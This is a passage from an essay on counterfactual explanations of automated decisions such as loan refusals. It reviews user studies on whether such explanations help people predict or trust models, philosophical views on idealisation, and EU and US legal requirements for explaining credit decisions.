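Checking what else changed is a more direct way to deal with shared habits. When building their matching method, Gat and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise food, service, ambiance and noise, and used them to discard edits that had changed the wrong concept. Such a filter can detect only changes listed in advance, so it would have missed the spelling. Reber and colleagues' double rewrite can reveal unlisted changes. If a text's score doesn't return to its original value after the concept is changed back, something else has changed too, though we can't tell what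 from the score.

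## What people conclude from a counterfactual, and what the law asks of it

An applicant who reads "with an income of £36,000 you would have got the loan" may conclude that £41,000 would have been enough too, which is false because of the lender's exception. Finding out whether true counterfactuals mislead people in this way takes experiments on readers, and researchers have run few. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review in which only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation included any user testing.

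### Predicting the next decision

Warren and colleagues' own experiment used SafeLimit, a simulated app that estimates whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. Its inputs are the person's weight and gender, how much they drank, how long they spent drinking and whether they had eaten. The 127 participants guessed the app's decision in 40 cases, and after each guess they saw the app's actual decision. One group also got a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. Another got a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a third got only the decision. Everyone then guessed 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

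Over both halves, people given counterfactuals were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those given causal explanations and 59.0% for those given no explanation. Only the difference between counterfactuals and no explanation was statistically significant. That is about two more correct answers in every 40, where guessing would get about 20. Warren and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.22, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among people, but the averages and spreads they report imply a d of about 0.6.

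Practice helped people only with gender and a full or empty stomach, the two features with only two possible values. For weight, units of alcohol and drinking time, people did no better in the second half than in the first, whichever explanation they had received. Income, debt and years in a job also have many possible values.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, also found that people predicted an app's decisions no more accurately after reading counterfactual explanations than after reading causal ones. The 177 participants used either the drink-driving app or a fictional app that classified chemicals as safe or unsafe to handle. They read 16 decisions with explanations and then predicted 16 new ones. Average accuracy was 66% for driving and 56% for chemicals. Those who got counterfactuals rated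 the explanations as more helpful. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind helped people predict.

In a second experiment, 173 other people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Overall, counterfactuals brought their decisions slightly closer to the app's, but causal explanations worked better in the cases that the app classed as unsafe.

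In a third experiment, which bears more directly on overshooting, Celar and Byrne reversed all the app's decisions and explanations, so that drinking less put people over the limit. After 16 such cases, participants predicted the app's new drink-driving decisions correctly only 42% of the time, worse than chance. They apparently expected the app's decisions to match what they already knew about alcohol, despite the cases they had just seen. With the unfamiliar chemicals, accuracy was 52%.

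Loan applicants surely also have a prior belief that lenders like high incomes, so they will probably read £36,000 as a minimum. The overshooting error is therefore likely, but these experiments didn't measure it. They didn't test a model with an exception like our lender's, since another drink always raises SafeLimit's estimate.

One remedy for overshooting is to give a range instead of a single figure. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested such explanations on 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices with help from a random forest. Some participants saw a single counterfactual house that the model would have priced €50,000 lower. Others saw either a range of values for each feature, SHAP scores, or no explanation.

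When participants had to predict the model's price for new houses, no type of explanation made a significant difference, though with about 59 people per group, the study could have missed a small effect. In another task, people saw the model's price and had to estimate the true one. Those given ranges made significantly smaller errors than those given no explanation, while the improvement from single counterfactuals was not significant (p = 0.079). The abstract's claim that the results "clearly show the superiority" of ranges is too strong, because the two counterfactual groups did not differ significantly from each other.

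Counterfactuals have done better as repeated feedback. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, had people feed imaginary aliens a mixture of five plants for 12 rounds, trying to make the pack grow. After every second round, players saw what they could have fed the aliens for a better result. One group got the closest counterfactuals, and the other got only ones that appeared in the model's training data, which was meant to make them more realistic. Among the 74 players who passed the quality checks, those given the closest counterfactuals had larger packs in the last two rounds (d = 0.69 and 1.10). *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), a companion study using the same game, found that players given counterfactuals also did better than players given no explanation.

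The aliens' diet had a condition similar to the lender's exception. Plant 2 helped only if the meal also had one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Players shown the closest counterfactuals learned to feed the aliens better, but when asked afterwards which plants mattered, they didn't do reliably better than chance. So people can use counterfactuals to make good choices without learning the rule. The players also had six rounds of feedback, whereas a refused applicant usually gets one letter.

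### Satisfaction is a different measurement

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people were much more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations (d = 0.76) and trusted the app more (d = 0.88), although the two groups' predictions were about equally accurate. People who got no explanation were nearly as satisfied as those who got counterfactuals. In Kuhl and colleagues' study, by contrast, one group learned more than the other, but both rated their counterfactuals as equally useful.

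People who are satisfied with an explanation can also trust a system when they shouldn't. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people given rule-based explanations reported understanding a system better than people given none. But they were no better at predicting its behaviour, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

Several recent studies collect only ratings. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated counterfactuals on qualities such as accuracy and satisfaction. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses 206 people's ratings of 30 scenarios to predict how satisfied users will be. These ratings can help designers write explanations that people like, but they can't show whether anyone has understood the model.

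### From the model to the world

The clearest evidence that a counterfactual can mislead comes from *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022). Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. Another group also got counterfactuals for nine factors, including that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. A control group heard nothing about AI.

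People who had read the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend that Tom make the changes, but they considered the factors no more predictive of salary than did people who saw only the AI's prediction. They mistook a feature that the system used for something that would raise Tom's pay. The effect was small, as group membership accounted for about 3% of the variation in answers. It was absent for education and choice of sector, which people already believed would affect pay.

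A second experiment with 271 people found the effect again and tested a remedy. Some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations described those correlations, not what causes higher pay. People who read the note and saw counterfactuals were no more willing to recommend the changes than people who saw only the prediction.

These readers drew a false conclusion about salaries, not about the AI system, so their error doesn't show that the counterfactuals misrepresented the model. It does mean that a lender who gives applicants a counterfactual can expect some to take it as advice about the world, and can reduce the problem with a short warning.

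### Whether a selective truth can give understanding

Philosophers disagree about how much accuracy understanding requires. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends post-hoc methods against the objection that they only rationalise a model's decisions. He argues that idealisations, which deliberately simplify or distort their subject, are important to understanding in science and can be important to understanding AI too. On this view, an explanation can provide adequate understanding of a model even if it doesn't match the model perfectly or work in a similar way.

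Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also rejects Rudin's inference from "must be wrong" to "must not be used", but she asks what separates a useful idealisation from a deceptive one. The ideal gas law distorts how gases behave, and scientists rightly keep using it. In 2021, the Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while those from farms spread much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the simplification. Both models contain falsehoods, so Sullivan concludes that falsehood alone can't explain what was wrong with the second.

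When a counterfactual is true, any distortion comes from how readers fill in what it omits, not from the counterfactual itself. Suppose our applicant concludes that the lender approves people in their position from £36,000 upwards. This idealised model of the lender is harmless to someone expecting a raise to £38,000, but it is wrong at £41,000 and would mislead someone expecting a raise to that amount. Now suppose the lender's letter mentions only income, when a man with the same application would have got the loan. This is more like the nitrogen model, because it directs attention away from the factor the applicant most needs to know about.

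Fleisher's argument shows that partial accounts can give understanding, but how much a particular account gives has to be tested empirically. If understanding a model means being able to predict its other decisions, Warren and colleagues' evidence suggests that counterfactuals give a little. That standard may be too strict, since people can understand why a lender refused them without being able to predict its decisions about other applicants. But even this narrower understanding requires knowing which factors counted against them, and a single counterfactual may not mention those factors.

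### The EU judgment of February 2025

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian court noted that the score indicated very good credit standing, contradicting the assessment that led to the refusal.

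An expert for the Austrian court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The CJEU instead held that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because ordinary people couldn't follow either. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used, and its main purpose is to let them give their view of the decision and contest it. A company can't avoid this duty by arguing that its system is complex.

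The judgment deals with counterfactuals in one sentence. For profiling like that in CK's case, the national court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is important support for counterfactuals, but it leaves the decision to the national court. The sentence also comes straight after the requirement that people be able to understand which data the system used. A letter that mentions only the £36,000 income would probably fail that requirement, because it doesn't show that debt and time in the job matter.

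A safer letter from our lender might read:

> We used your income, your debt and your time in your job. We would have accepted you if your income had been anywhere from £36,000 to £40,000, your debt had been £3,000 or less, or you had been in your job for at least four years, with the other two unchanged. We refuse everyone who earns over £40,000 and has been in their job for less than three years.

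All of this is true of the model, and an applicant could follow it. The lender may object that it reveals a trade secret, because a competitor could use it to reconstruct most of the formula. Under the judgment, a company that objects this way must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

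### The American rule

US credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) covers how this requirement applies to complex algorithms. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on the reasons listed in its sample forms if those weren't the real ones.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, not the circulars. The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, but none of the three main changes that the law firm Cooley describes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns these notices.

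Both the EU and US standards require the explanation to match the real decision, so a lender that took its reasons from an inaccurate surrogate could breach either one. But a counterfactual that is true of the real model may still fail the US standard because, like the one about a £3,000 debt, it may leave out all the principal reasons.

### Which purposes a true counterfactual serves

To contest a decision, a person needs a counterfactual about the right feature. Suppose our applicant's debt was really £2,500, and the lender recorded it as £6,000 by mistake. The correct score is 30 − 5 + 6 = 31, so the lender should have approved the loan. A letter saying that a debt of £3,000 would have been enough gives the applicant a decisive argument. A letter saying the same of a £36,000 income is just as true, but it gives them no reason to check their debt. (In the EU they could still find the mistake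 by asking for their data, which the CJEU treats as a separate part of the right of access.)

CK's case shows that the other half of a pointwise claim, the output on the actual input, also matters. If someone had run CK's data through the system that produced the refusal, they could have seen at once that the result contradicted the score she was given.

Counterfactuals are less reliable for recourse, because a pointwise claim concerns an application the lender has already rejected. The applicant also needs to know that the change is possible, that it won't affect anything else in the application, and that the lender will still accept it later. They may also not want the closest option. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study with 20 people in which the counterfactual that users preferred matched the one chosen for closeness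 in only 63.81% of cases.

Auditors get the most from pointwise claims because they can choose which inputs to alter, such as only the recorded sex on a refused application. This kind of evidence may matter more in US credit cases now that the amended Regulation B eliminates the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group. A claim that the lender treated someone differently because of sex doesn't depend on that test, and a pair of runs that differ only in recorded sex supports it directly. The same pair would miss a model that doesn't use recorded sex but uses another feature as a stand-in for it.
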